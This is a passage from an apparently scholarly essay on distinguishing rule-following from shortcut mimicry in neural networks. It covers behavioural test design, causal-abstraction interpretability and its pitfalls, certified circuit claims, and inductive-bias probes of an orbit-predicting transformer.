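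These results are hard to reconcile with the flip rates, which fell in both transformers and MLPs as more words had fixed roles. Li and Webb do not give the vocabulary size for that fall. Their graphs of the flip rate during training use 100 words, but networks with 100 words and no fixed roles had a flip rate of 5% when they first became accurate, so the 98% probably comes from longer training or a larger vocabulary. If the flip rate also falls with 10,000 words, some networks pass the reversed test perfectly while showing almost no sign of an abstract role.

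This could happen because the reversed test catches only some shortcuts. Suppose that in training the A words are always animals and the B words are always tools, although the groups in the experiment were arbitrary. One shortcut is to give the fourth word if the third is an animal and the fifth word if the third is a tool. Another is to give whichever of the last two words is the same kind as the third. Both work perfectly in training.

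| Puzzle | Rule | Shortcut by place | Shortcut by kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: cat pen cat, dog cup | dog | dog | dog |
| All roles reversed: pen cat pen, cup dog | cup | dog | cup |
| Only the last two reversed: cat pen cat, cup dog | cup | cup | dog |

Reversing all the roles exposes the shortcut by place but not the one by kind. Reversing only the last two words does the opposite.

The shortcut by kind would also explain the low flip rate. In the fixed-role experiment, Li and Webb took their averages from ordinary puzzles and applied them to reversed ones. For a network that relies on kind, e_B − e_A is roughly the difference between tools and animals. In "pen cat pen" the third word is already a tool, so adding that difference does not change the answer. It is a conjecture that their networks used this shortcut, but puzzles with only the last two words reversed would test it.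 A tester who had considered only the shortcut by place would have mistaken a network that used the shortcut by kind for one that followed the rule.

### How many altered questions a test needs

Even with the right altered questions, one answer is rarely enough to tell the two kinds of model apart, because a model with the rule sometimes makes mistakes and a mimic sometimes guesses correctly. Suppose a rule-user gets 95% of the altered questions right and a mimic 50%. A correct answer is then 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times as likely from the rule-user, and a wrong one 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 times as likely. The combined evidence from several answers is the product of their ratios. Five correct answers favour the rule-user by 1.9⁵, or about 25 to 1. If a sixth answer is wrong, the ratio drops to about 2.5 to 1.

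Logarithms make it easier to work out how many questions a test needs on average. If a rule-user is right with probability p and a mimic with probability q, the expected log-likelihood ratio per question, when the model really is a rule-user, is

D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

With p = 0.95 and q = 0.5, this gives

D = 0.95 × 0.642 − 0.05 × 2.303 ≈ 0.495

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 ≈ 3.00, so the expected evidence reaches that level after 3.00 / 0.495, or about 6 questions. If the mimic gets 90% right, D is only 0.0167 and the test needs about 180 questions. As the mimic's accuracy q approaches p, the number of questions needed grows without limit.

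When the model is a mimic, the test is somewhat shorter. It takes about 4 questions to reach 20 to 1 against the rule if the mimic gets 50% right, and about 145 questions if it gets 90% right.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Fifty versions of one riddle with different names may provide little more evidence than a single question, because a model that gets one wrong will probably get the rest wrong. The figures also treat the mimic's success rate as known, when it depends on which shortcut the mimic uses.

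Choosing better questions can greatly reduce how many are needed. When only the last two words are reversed, a network that goes by kind should nearly always be wrong. If it still gets 5% right by luck, and a network that follows the rule gets 95% right, each correct answer favours the rule by 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1. Two correct answers are then stronger evidence than the 180 questions needed against a mimic that gets 90% right.

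### Naming the rival in advance

A wrong answer to an altered question is ambiguous, because a model that has the rule may still fail to apply it. The answer is more informative if the tester has predicted which mistake a particular shortcut would produce.

In base 9, 25 + 36 is 62, but a model that recites base-10 sums would answer 61. Suppose a model that applies the base-9 rule makes mistakes 5% of the time, spread evenly over ten wrong answers including 61. It then has a 0.5% chance of answering 61. If a reciting model has a 90% chance of giving that answer, then an answer of 61 favours reciting by 180 to 1.

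Now suppose that the tester had no shortcut in mind and looks for one after seeing the answer. If there are ten equally plausible shortcuts, each leading to a different wrong answer, one of them will fit whatever mistake the model makes. Averaged over the ten, the probability of the observed mistake is only 9%, so the evidence favours some shortcut over the rule by 18 to 1. The evidence still favours the shortcut that fits over the rule by 180 to 1, but that shortcut was only one of ten candidates to begin with.

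*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training often leaves a network with several disconnected versions of what should be one ability. One of its examples is that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 10 animals when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It gave the same answers in all three trials of each problem. Kumar and colleagues call this clear evidence that the model added in different ways in different contexts. That may be right, but their hypothesis gave no reason beforehand to expect an error with animals rather than stationery. GPT-4 no longer made the mistake, and they allow that its adding may have become unified or may still be fragmented but work in more contexts. Their hypothesis is therefore compatible with both the failure and its disappearance, so it gets little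 support from either.

Li and Webb's reversed test is stronger in this respect because they set the roles themselves, so they knew before testing which associations would mislead a network.

### Equal scores after different training

It also helps to decide in advance what counts as the same behaviour. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, studied small networks that classified handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Two networks counted as matched if both were at least 97% accurate and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points.

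The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same images of all ten digits, in the same order. Of 20 pairs, 16 met the criterion within 10,000 updates of this shared training.

Mutlu compared the networks' internal activations using centered kernel alignment, which measures how closely two networks agree on which images resemble one another. The score is 1 minus the average alignment for two layers, so 0 means complete agreement and higher scores mean greater differences. The matched pairs had a mean score of 0.139. In a separate run with five pairs, the score was still 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, although the accuracies differed by only 0.18 points on average. In a further control, both networks learned all ten digits in each of the first two phases, upright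 in one and rotated by 90 degrees in the other. All five pairs matched, with a mean score of 0.162.

But equally accurate networks can still make different mistakes. The matched pairs disagreed on an average of 3.1% of the images, so a tester could have told them apart by comparing their answers one by one.

The two networks apparently held much the same information about the digits but arranged it differently, so their different activations do not mean that one had structure and the other lacked it. Mutlu trained new classifiers on each network's activations. With 500 labelled images per digit, the classifiers' accuracy was practically equal for the two networks. With 50, it differed slightly, by 0.58 points on average.

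### Models that agree on every input

For some models that differ internally, comparing answers one by one would not help either. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed the simplest case mathematically. A linear network with two layers multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W₁ and the result by a second matrix W₂. For any invertible matrix Q,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

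The activations between the layers change from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same for every x. For example, if the weights are single numbers instead of matrices, a network with weights 2 and 3 and one with weights 1 and 6 both multiply their input by 6.

Braun and colleagues proved that these hidden activations can take almost any form while the network still solves its task. In one example, the plotted activations form the shape of an elephant. The researchers also adjusted a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the digit it assigned to any training image.

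These linear networks can pass two common behavioural tests, low error on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs, without their activations reflecting the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does force the activations to reflect it. If both weights in the small example receive independent random errors of the same typical size, the expected squared error of the output grows with the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2² + 3² = 13 for one network and 1² + 6² = 37 for the other, so the second is almost three times as sensitive. The networks that best withstand such noise have small, balanced weights, and inputs that the task treats alike then tend to have similar activations. But a tester who can only send questions to a model cannot add noise to its weights.

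Many of these internal differences are also irrelevant to whether a model reasons. It would make no sense to call the network with weights 2 and 3 a rule-user and the one with weights 1 and 6 a mimic. An internal difference matters here only if it has consequences when something changes.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues looked for such consequences in networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so running it on all 65,536 positions (256 × 256) shows everything it does within the frame.

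One of their networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary program altered the networks behind them to produce the next generation. The researchers converted the skull network into an equivalent one with ordinary layers. They then trained a second network of the same design, starting from random weights, to copy the skull for 100,000 steps, and the two pictures look identical.

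Every hidden unit also has a value at each position, so the researchers could draw the units as pictures too. In the evolved network, many of these pictures are symmetrical from the early layers on, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The evolved network contains only 24 distinct patterns, because the other units copy patterns from earlier layers. The trained network has many irregular patterns through 12 layers, and the symmetry appears only in the output.

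The researchers then varied one weight at a time. One weight in the evolved network opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. Every weight they tried in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no obvious meaning. Pairs of networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results.

Kumar and colleagues found only slightly more order in the trained network when they re-expressed its activations in terms of their main directions of variation. This weakens the objection that the network might be just as orderly if one looked at combinations of units instead of single ones. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the units are combined, and the two networks still responded differently.

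Kumar and colleagues call the trained skull an imposter, but three pictures are a narrow basis for a claim about neural networks in general, and they judged the regularity mostly by eye. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss through small weight adjustments, also isn't limited to ordinary training. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a butterfly network with an added penalty. A second network compressed and reconstructed the first one's activations, and the penalty was higher when the reconstruction was poor. Since regular patterns are easier to compress, this encouraged regularity in the activations. The picture was nearly identical to the one from ordinary training, but the hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. Kumar and colleagues had allowed for this possibility, and the newer result narrows their finding to training without such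 a penalty.

The penalty also affected behaviour in a second experiment, in which Sheppard and colleagues trained transformers on division modulo 97. Networks often learn the training problems in this task long before they can solve new ones. The most effective version of the penalty cut the number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on new problems to about a twelfth. Testing the networks on new problems partway through training would therefore have separated some that looked equally good on the training problems.

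### Telling them apart by further training

Two networks that give the same outputs now may give different outputs after the same additional training. The function |x| provides a small example. Let max(0, x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. One network could compute

y = k[max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

and another

y = a max(0, x) + b max(0, −x)

Suppose one network computes k|x|, and a second computes a|x| for positive x and b|x| for negative x. If k, a and b are all 1, both networks output |x| for every x. Suppose training on positive numbers then lowers the slope there to 0.5 by changing only k in the first network and only a in the second. This also changes the first network's outputs for negative x, but not the second's. At x = −2, the first network now outputs 1 and the second still outputs 2.

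Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, used further training to compare networks in this way. They built one network for |x| by hand, with two halves that shared later weights, and trained others from scratch to fit the same function. They then trained both kinds on positive numbers only, lowering the target's slope in small steps from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again. After 20 such cycles, the hand-built network had become only slightly less accurate at computing |x| for negative numbers, while the others had become much less accurate.

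They repeated the comparison with the evolved Picbreeder networks and ordinarily trained copies. For the skull, they trained both networks on one region of the picture as the mouth gradually opened and closed. After 30 cycles, the evolved network had kept the rest of the face intact, while the ordinary one had corrupted it. They had searched for the best size, activation function and training method for the ordinary networks, so poor settings probably don't explain the result.

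The advantage disappeared when the new material did not fit the network's structure. When the researchers painted an X on one side of the skull, both networks forgot a great deal. Training the hand-built network for |x| towards a sawtooth made it forget more than the others, and a single large change of slope also damaged it. So for this test, too, the tester has to predict which changes a network with the relevant structure should be able to absorb.

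Most of the new pictures came from varying a weight in the evolved networks, which could have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore used an image-editing model to make other versions of the skull, one with a smaller nose and one with its mouth open in a different way. The evolved network again forgot less on both, although they report that not every generated picture worked equally well.

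## Whether looking inside a model can settle the matter

Two networks can answer every test question identically and still work differently, so researchers also look inside them. An interchange intervention shows whether one part of a network's activity affects its answer. To claim that the network follows a particular algorithm, a researcher must also show a match called a causal abstraction, in which each variable in the algorithm corresponds to some part of the network's activations and changing either one has the same effect.

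### Matching an algorithm to a network

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the idea with a task that psychologists use to study abstract thought in children and animals. The solver sees two pairs of objects and answers "yes" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Using the digits 0 and 1, the answer is "yes" for "1 1, 0 0" and "1 0, 0 1", and "no" for "1 1, 0 1".

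The researcher first chooses an algorithm, which here has two inner variables. B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second does. The answer is "yes" if B₁ and B₂ are equal.

The next step is to map these variables to activations. In a simplified version of a network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand, four hidden units compare the digits x₁ to x₄:

u₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), u₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), u₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), u₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

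If the first pair matches, u₁ and u₂ are both 0; otherwise, one of them is 1. The natural map therefore assigns B₁ to u₁ and u₂, and B₂ to u₃ and u₄. Later layers output "yes" if u₁ + u₂ equals u₃ + u₄.

The researcher then makes the same change in the algorithm and the network. In the last row of the table, B₁ in the algorithm and units u₁ and u₂ in the network take their values from the second input, while everything else stays as it was for the first input.

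| Input | B₁ | B₂ | Algorithm's answer | u₁ + u₂ | u₃ + u₄ | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1, 0 1 | match | no match | no | 0 | 1 | no |
| 1 0, 0 0 | no match | match | no | 1 | 0 | no |
| First input, with B₁ from the second | no match | no match | yes | 1 | 1 | yes |

Both inputs have the answer "no", so the "yes" after the exchange cannot be a stored answer carried over from either.

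Finally, the researcher repeats this for many pairs of inputs and for both variables. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm. The hand-built network scores 100%.

An algorithm's variables rarely match separate groups of units in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a network on this task and found no group of units that corresponded to B₁ or B₂. They found a match after rotating the activations, which means replacing them with new coordinates, each a weighted sum of the original activations. A program finds the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until the network and the algorithm agree on as many exchanges as possible. The researcher then scores the rotation on exchanges the program didn't use. But the program trains the map between network and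 algorithm to produce agreement, and a map more flexible than a rotation can produce agreement even when the network doesn't implement the algorithm.

### When the map does the work

A variation on another example from Geiger and colleagues shows how. Suppose a network has memorized the answer to each of the sixteen possible inputs and stores the answer for the current input in a unit M, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Another unit, D, is 1 if the first pair matches, but no later part of the network uses it. The network outputs the answer in M, so it doesn't compare the two pairs.

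Now let B₁ be D, and let B₂ be 1 if D and M are equal and 0 if they differ. This gives the right values of B₁ and B₂ for every input. For "1 1, 0 1", D is 1 and M is 0, so B₁ is 1 and B₂ is 0. If the researcher changes B₁ to 0 and translates the result back into activations, D becomes 0. B₂ is still 0, so M has to differ from D and becomes 1. The network then outputs "yes", as the algorithm requires. Its output also matches the algorithm's for every other exchange, so a network that only recalls stored answers scores 100%.

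The map makes the comparison that the network never makes. A rotation couldn't do this, because changing D from 1 to 0 has to raise M in some cases and lower it in others, and under a rotation that change always moves M in the same direction.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved a general version of this result. If the map can be any reversible function, then under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves that task. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts are. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, and for each possible output, every layer must have some activation that produces it. The network must also have enough room for the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the network's layers.

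The reason is much the same as in the small example. If every input produces unique activations, a map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After an exchange, it can set the activations to ones that produce whatever answer the algorithm gives.

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether a program can learn such maps in practice. They trained a small network on the matching task, using lists of four numbers as the objects, and compared rotations with a non-linear map, a reversible neural network. With rotations, the score for the two-variable algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, so comparing layers seemed to show where the variables were easiest to find. With the non-linear map, the score was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on an untrained network with random weights.

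They obtained similar results with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Before any training, non-linear maps gave nearly perfect scores for models of every size, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-weight model, and their score rose roughly as the model's accuracy did.

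A high score from a sufficiently flexible map is therefore no evidence that a network uses the algorithm. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step, scored about 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues think their map was too small for this algorithm.

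The objection also has little force against Li and Webb's activation swap, which used fixed averages rather than a trained map.

### Many circuits in one small network

Even without a flexible map, a network may have several explanations that fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

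They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to label the units as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched the units' activations. They found an average of 535.8 labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They tried two of the many possible algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, and the other checks whether only the first is 1 or only the second is. They found 159 ways to map these algorithms onto the network with a perfect interchange score. Both algorithms had perfect maps, so the score could not distinguish between them.

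The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations but still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

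Some of these ambiguities matter less than one would think from the numbers. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little noise the researchers added, so learning the rule hardly differs from memorizing the table. The circuit test is also weak, because deleting the rest of the network shows what a circuit can do alone, not what it contributes when the whole network is running.

The maps with perfect interchange scores are harder to dismiss, because they come from interventions on the whole network. If two algorithms with different intermediate steps both pass, the test doesn't show which steps the network takes. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may not have this problem, but argue that anyone who thinks so should explain why.

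### Restricting what counts as a match

An obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. One reason to do so is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a later layer can easily use a variable that a weighted sum can pick out. A map that needs many layers of its own may find information that the network cannot use.

But networks don't have to store variables in this way. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat sequences using non-linear codes. They say that no one has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. A tester who allows only rotations would miss such a variable if it existed. Rotations can also give misleading results. Sutter and colleagues report that some scored higher than the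 model's own accuracy, which suggests that these rotations had partly learned the task.

Another reply is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with a different set. The map had apparently learned what to do with particular names. If it had captured a variable for the order of the names, it should have worked with any names the model could handle.

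Geiger and colleagues rely most on this reply. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, any algorithm that some map can match to it, because the map lets a researcher control the network's answers. But they deny that every such match explains the network's behaviour, since a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. For instance, if a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the two-variable algorithm, we would expect her to manage pairs of arrows too, once she can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict whether a model would answer correctly on altered versions of a task.

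Internal evidence then depends partly on behaviour, which seems right. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers have overlooked how much a system's behaviour, such as how it fails in unusual cases, can reveal about its mechanism. Li and Webb's reversed puzzles are a test of this sort.

Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation must account for every component. If a circuit leaves out part of the network, the researcher should show that disturbing that part doesn't affect the behaviour. This would rule out many of the 85 circuits, unless several work in parallel and each can make up for the loss of another, in which case no single circuit is the whole explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest circuit would be enough, since having one more unit than a rival doesn't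 make a circuit wrong.

Williams and colleagues question whether a network must have a single correct explanation. A biologist can truthfully describe a nerve cell as firing or describe the ion channels that make it fire. Explanations of a network can likewise both be true if they describe it at different levels of detail. But if two explanations imply different results when a researcher changes a particular activation, at most one of them can be right.

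Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models use the same algorithm without having to name it. They compare the models' activations with those of variants that should work in the same way. They tested this on transformers that detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-designed methods sorted the list, and two counted the numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting. A tester could perhaps use the same comparison with a known mimic and a known rule-user, but would need examples of both that resemble the model in question.

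### How much evidence a claim about a mechanism needs

In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask which claims about a network's mechanism an experiment can establish, and how many trials it needs. They define a certificate as a procedure that may stop after any trial and assert a claim, and whose probability of asserting a false claim is at most α (for example, 5%), whatever the network's true mechanism.

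The number of trials depends on how easily the experiment can tell the true mechanism from others for which the claim is false. He and colleagues measure this by an information distance:

D* = max_w min_θ′ Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

Here θ is the true mechanism, and θ′ is any mechanism that would make the claim false. The letter a stands for a type of trial, such as exchanging a particular set of activations, and w_a is the share of trials of that type. P_θ^a is the probability distribution over the results of a trial of type a under mechanism θ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio from one trial. It is the same quantity as the D calculated in the previous section for a rule-user and a mimic.

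To find D*, one takes the false alternative that is hardest to rule out and chooses the mix of trials that best separates it from the truth. He and colleagues prove that any certificate sure to assert the claim eventually needs, on average, at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials. With α = 0.05, this is the same calculation that gave about 6 questions in the previous section. They also prove that an experimenter who doesn't know the mechanism in advance can approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

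If D* is zero, no number of trials is enough. This happens when a mechanism that makes the claim false gives exactly the same results as one that makes it true, in every trial the experimenter can run. For example, a behavioural test cannot distinguish two systems with the same input-output law, meaning the same probability of each output for every input. Each trial has an average log-likelihood ratio of zero, so more trials add no evidence.

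He and colleagues built such a pair from units that are either on or off. In one system, each of four units turns on if an odd number of the other three are on, apart from occasional errors. In the other, each unit copies the one before it, also with occasional errors. The input is the first unit's state, and the experimenter reads the output two steps later.

In the system with feedback, the starting state of each unit except the input affects the output through two routes that cancel out, so only the input matters. The researchers chose the error rates so that the output equals the input about 58% of the time in both systems, which means these tests cannot tell the systems apart, however many are run.

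Recording one internal unit can distinguish the chain from the system with feedback. After the first step, the second unit in the chain depends only on the input, while in the system with feedback it also depends on the starting states of the third and fourth units. Even with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, recording one unit gives average evidence of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same evidence after about four.

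The two systems differ in integrated information, which is 0.28 bits for the system with feedback and zero for the chain. This quantity comes from a theory of consciousness and measures how much a system's parts constrain one another as a whole. The theory is controversial, but He and colleagues use the quantity as a test case because behaviour does not determine it. Their result depends on reading the output after exactly two steps, and a test with a different delay might separate the systems.

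Access to part of a network may not be enough to identify its mechanism. When the researchers left one of the four units unrecorded in a similar system, mechanisms that differed by up to 1.13 bits produced identical data, and more trials of the same kind did not distinguish them. With several hidden units, intervening once on one of them removed an ambiguity that longer recordings did not.

### Circuits in equally accurate networks

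He and his colleagues then applied the theory to trained networks. They define a circuit's size as the smallest number of components whose activations must be swapped between two inputs for the network to give the other input's answer in more than a chosen share of cases, usually 90%.

The researchers trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each to read a string of six bits and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were 100% accurate. To measure the circuits, they let a network read three bits, replaced the activations of some units with those produced by three different bits, and let the network read three more. If the network first reads 110, receives activations from 100 and then reads 010, it should report an even number of 1s, because 100 and 010 contain two. Without the replacement, it should report an odd number.

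Ten networks had circuits of two units, nineteen had circuits of three, and one had a circuit of four, so equally accurate networks did not always have circuits of the same size. But the 90% threshold can exaggerate small differences. If a network's best pair of units succeeds in 91% of cases, its circuit has two units, but at 89% it needs at least three. With a 95% threshold, one language model's circuit went from two attention heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed. Two networks with circuits of different sizes may also use the same algorithm, since one may only spread the same variable over more units.

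The closer a set of components' success rate is to a threshold, the more trials it takes to show that the rate exceeds it. If the components succeed in 94% of cases, showing that their success rate exceeds 90% takes at least about 290 trials. The minimum is about 1,260 trials for a success rate of 92% and about 5,230 for 91%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the minimum number of trials. The certificates that He and colleagues used for circuits required between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum.

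These procedures keep researchers from mistaking luck for a real result. If researchers try hundreds of sets of heads on the same 100 prompts, some sets will do well by luck, and the best one may be among them. In six models of GPT-2 size, reporting the best set produced claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The certificates led to none of these false claims in 3,600 audits.

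The largest test covered seven open models from the Qwen2.5, SmolLM2 and Granite 3.1 families, with 0.4 to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were the sentences about two people, naming a country's capital, and answering simple multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the researchers searched for small sets of attention heads, estimated their success rates, and recorded each claim with its predicted cost. They then tested the claims on new pairs of prompts.

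Of 223 claims that a certain number of heads was enough, they certified 220, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. In 89% of cases, the number of interventions fell within a range they had predicted with 80% confidence. The three claims they did not certify may still be true.

Showing that no smaller set is enough takes more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every one. Testing all the pairs of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. For naming capitals, the circuit had exactly two heads in the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in the versions with 0.5 and 3 billion. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

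### What a certified circuit shows about reasoning

A certified claim of this kind establishes that the answer causally depends on information carried by a small set of heads, at least for prompts like those in the test, but it does not identify that information. In the sentences about two people, the original and replacement prompts had different answers, and the researchers exchanged the heads' outputs at the last word. The exchange would succeed whether those heads carried the relation between the names or only the finished answer. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using two prompts with the same answer.

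A model that names Paris as the capital of France may have memorized the fact, and two attention heads that bring "Paris" to the last position would still pass. If structure and a stored association both predict a successful exchange, a certificate is equally compatible with either.

The claim therefore has to be one that would be false of a mimic. For the ABA and ABB puzzles, a suitable claim is that exchanging the role signal changes the answer in more than 90% of new puzzles, including those with unfamiliar words. If the true rate is 98%, He and colleagues' formula gives a minimum of about 58 trials. Running that many trials is easy, but it is hard to choose an intervention and a set of puzzles that a mimic could not pass.

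The guarantee also covers only the error from testing a limited number of cases. He and colleagues exchanged whole attention heads in these circuit audits, so a flexible map could not have produced their results. They point out that their method works equally well for variables that a program has learned to find in the activations. But the objection of Sutter and colleagues would then apply, because a certificate could correctly confirm that a non-linear map scores above 75% on an untrained network without showing anything about what the network had learned.

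### Models that outsiders cannot open

All these methods require a researcher to read and replace activations. The companies with the strongest closed models let outsiders send prompts and read replies but do not release the weights needed for such experiments, so Studdiford and Lupyan could not inspect GPT-5.2.

Developers can run the experiments themselves and publish the results, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Outsiders can check whether the published reasoning is sound, but they cannot repeat the interventions, try them on new prompts or test a rival explanation. The model also dates from 2024, so the results may not hold for its successors.

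Researchers can test open models independently if they have enough computing power. Yang and colleagues examined a model with 70 billion weights, about nine times as many as the largest model that He and colleagues audited. The computing power needed for He and colleagues' stricter tests rises quickly with model size, because a model with twice as many attention heads has about four times as many pairs to rule out.

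## Whether accurate prediction shows that a model has learned the process

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, so he could predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later showed that the ellipses result from a force between the sun and the planet, and that the same force explains tides and falling stones. A neural network that predicts orbits accurately might therefore use Kepler's method, Newton's, or neither.

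In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The model learned to predict the next position much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

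On new solar systems, the model's predictions had an R² above 0.9999. R² is a common measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The model's mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of assuming the planet stays where it is when predicting one step ahead, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

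### What the model carries over to a new task

To find out what produced these predictions, Vafa and colleagues studied how the model learned something new. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others, a preference researchers call an inductive bias. Someone who sees that 1 gives 2 and 2 gives 4 may expect 3 to give 6 or 8, depending on whether they favour doubling or powers of two. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should favour rules that depend on the state of the system, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, because these determine how an orbit continues.

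The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe. They first made 100 small datasets, each of which paired 100 points on various orbits with numbers calculated from the state, using a simple formula that differed between datasets. They then trained a separate copy of the model on each dataset and ran all the copies on the same new orbits. Finally, they checked whether orbits in similar states received similar answers. For comparison, they used an "oracle", a simple model that receives the state directly.

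The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the model to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they gave the model the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in a larger set of solar systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. For one sample of the model's predictions, the program found that F was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and for another, to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Of the five formulas it found for five samples, three did not contain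 the distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The evidence does not fully support this, because a single trained network produced all five sets of predictions. When no short formula fits well, a search may return a different bad formula for each sample. The differences among the five formulas therefore tell us less than the fact that none of them resembled Newton's law.

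Mass also poses a problem. A heavier planet feels a stronger force but is proportionally harder to move, so it follows practically the same path as a lighter one. The transformer therefore could not learn a planet's mass from its orbit, whereas the oracle was given the mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the training data. They also tested pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move and their paths reveal the masses. The results were nearly the same, and the symbolic regression gave m₁/eʳ.

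They ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the true strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt described the task as predicting "outcomes" and did not mention force. Most of the predictions were poor. The task is not hard for someone who suspects an inverse-square law, because for a single planet the law reduces to F = k/r², and one labelled point is enough to find k. Newton's law certainly appears many times in the models' training data, so their failure suggests that they did not recognize where the law applied, rather than that they had never learned it.

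### Legal moves and whole boards

Vafa and colleagues repeated their test on two simpler worlds with a finite number of states. In one, a marker moves left or right or stays put on a line of up to five positions. The other is the board game Othello, in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The models received only the sequence of moves, not the state, which was the marker's position or the layout of the board.

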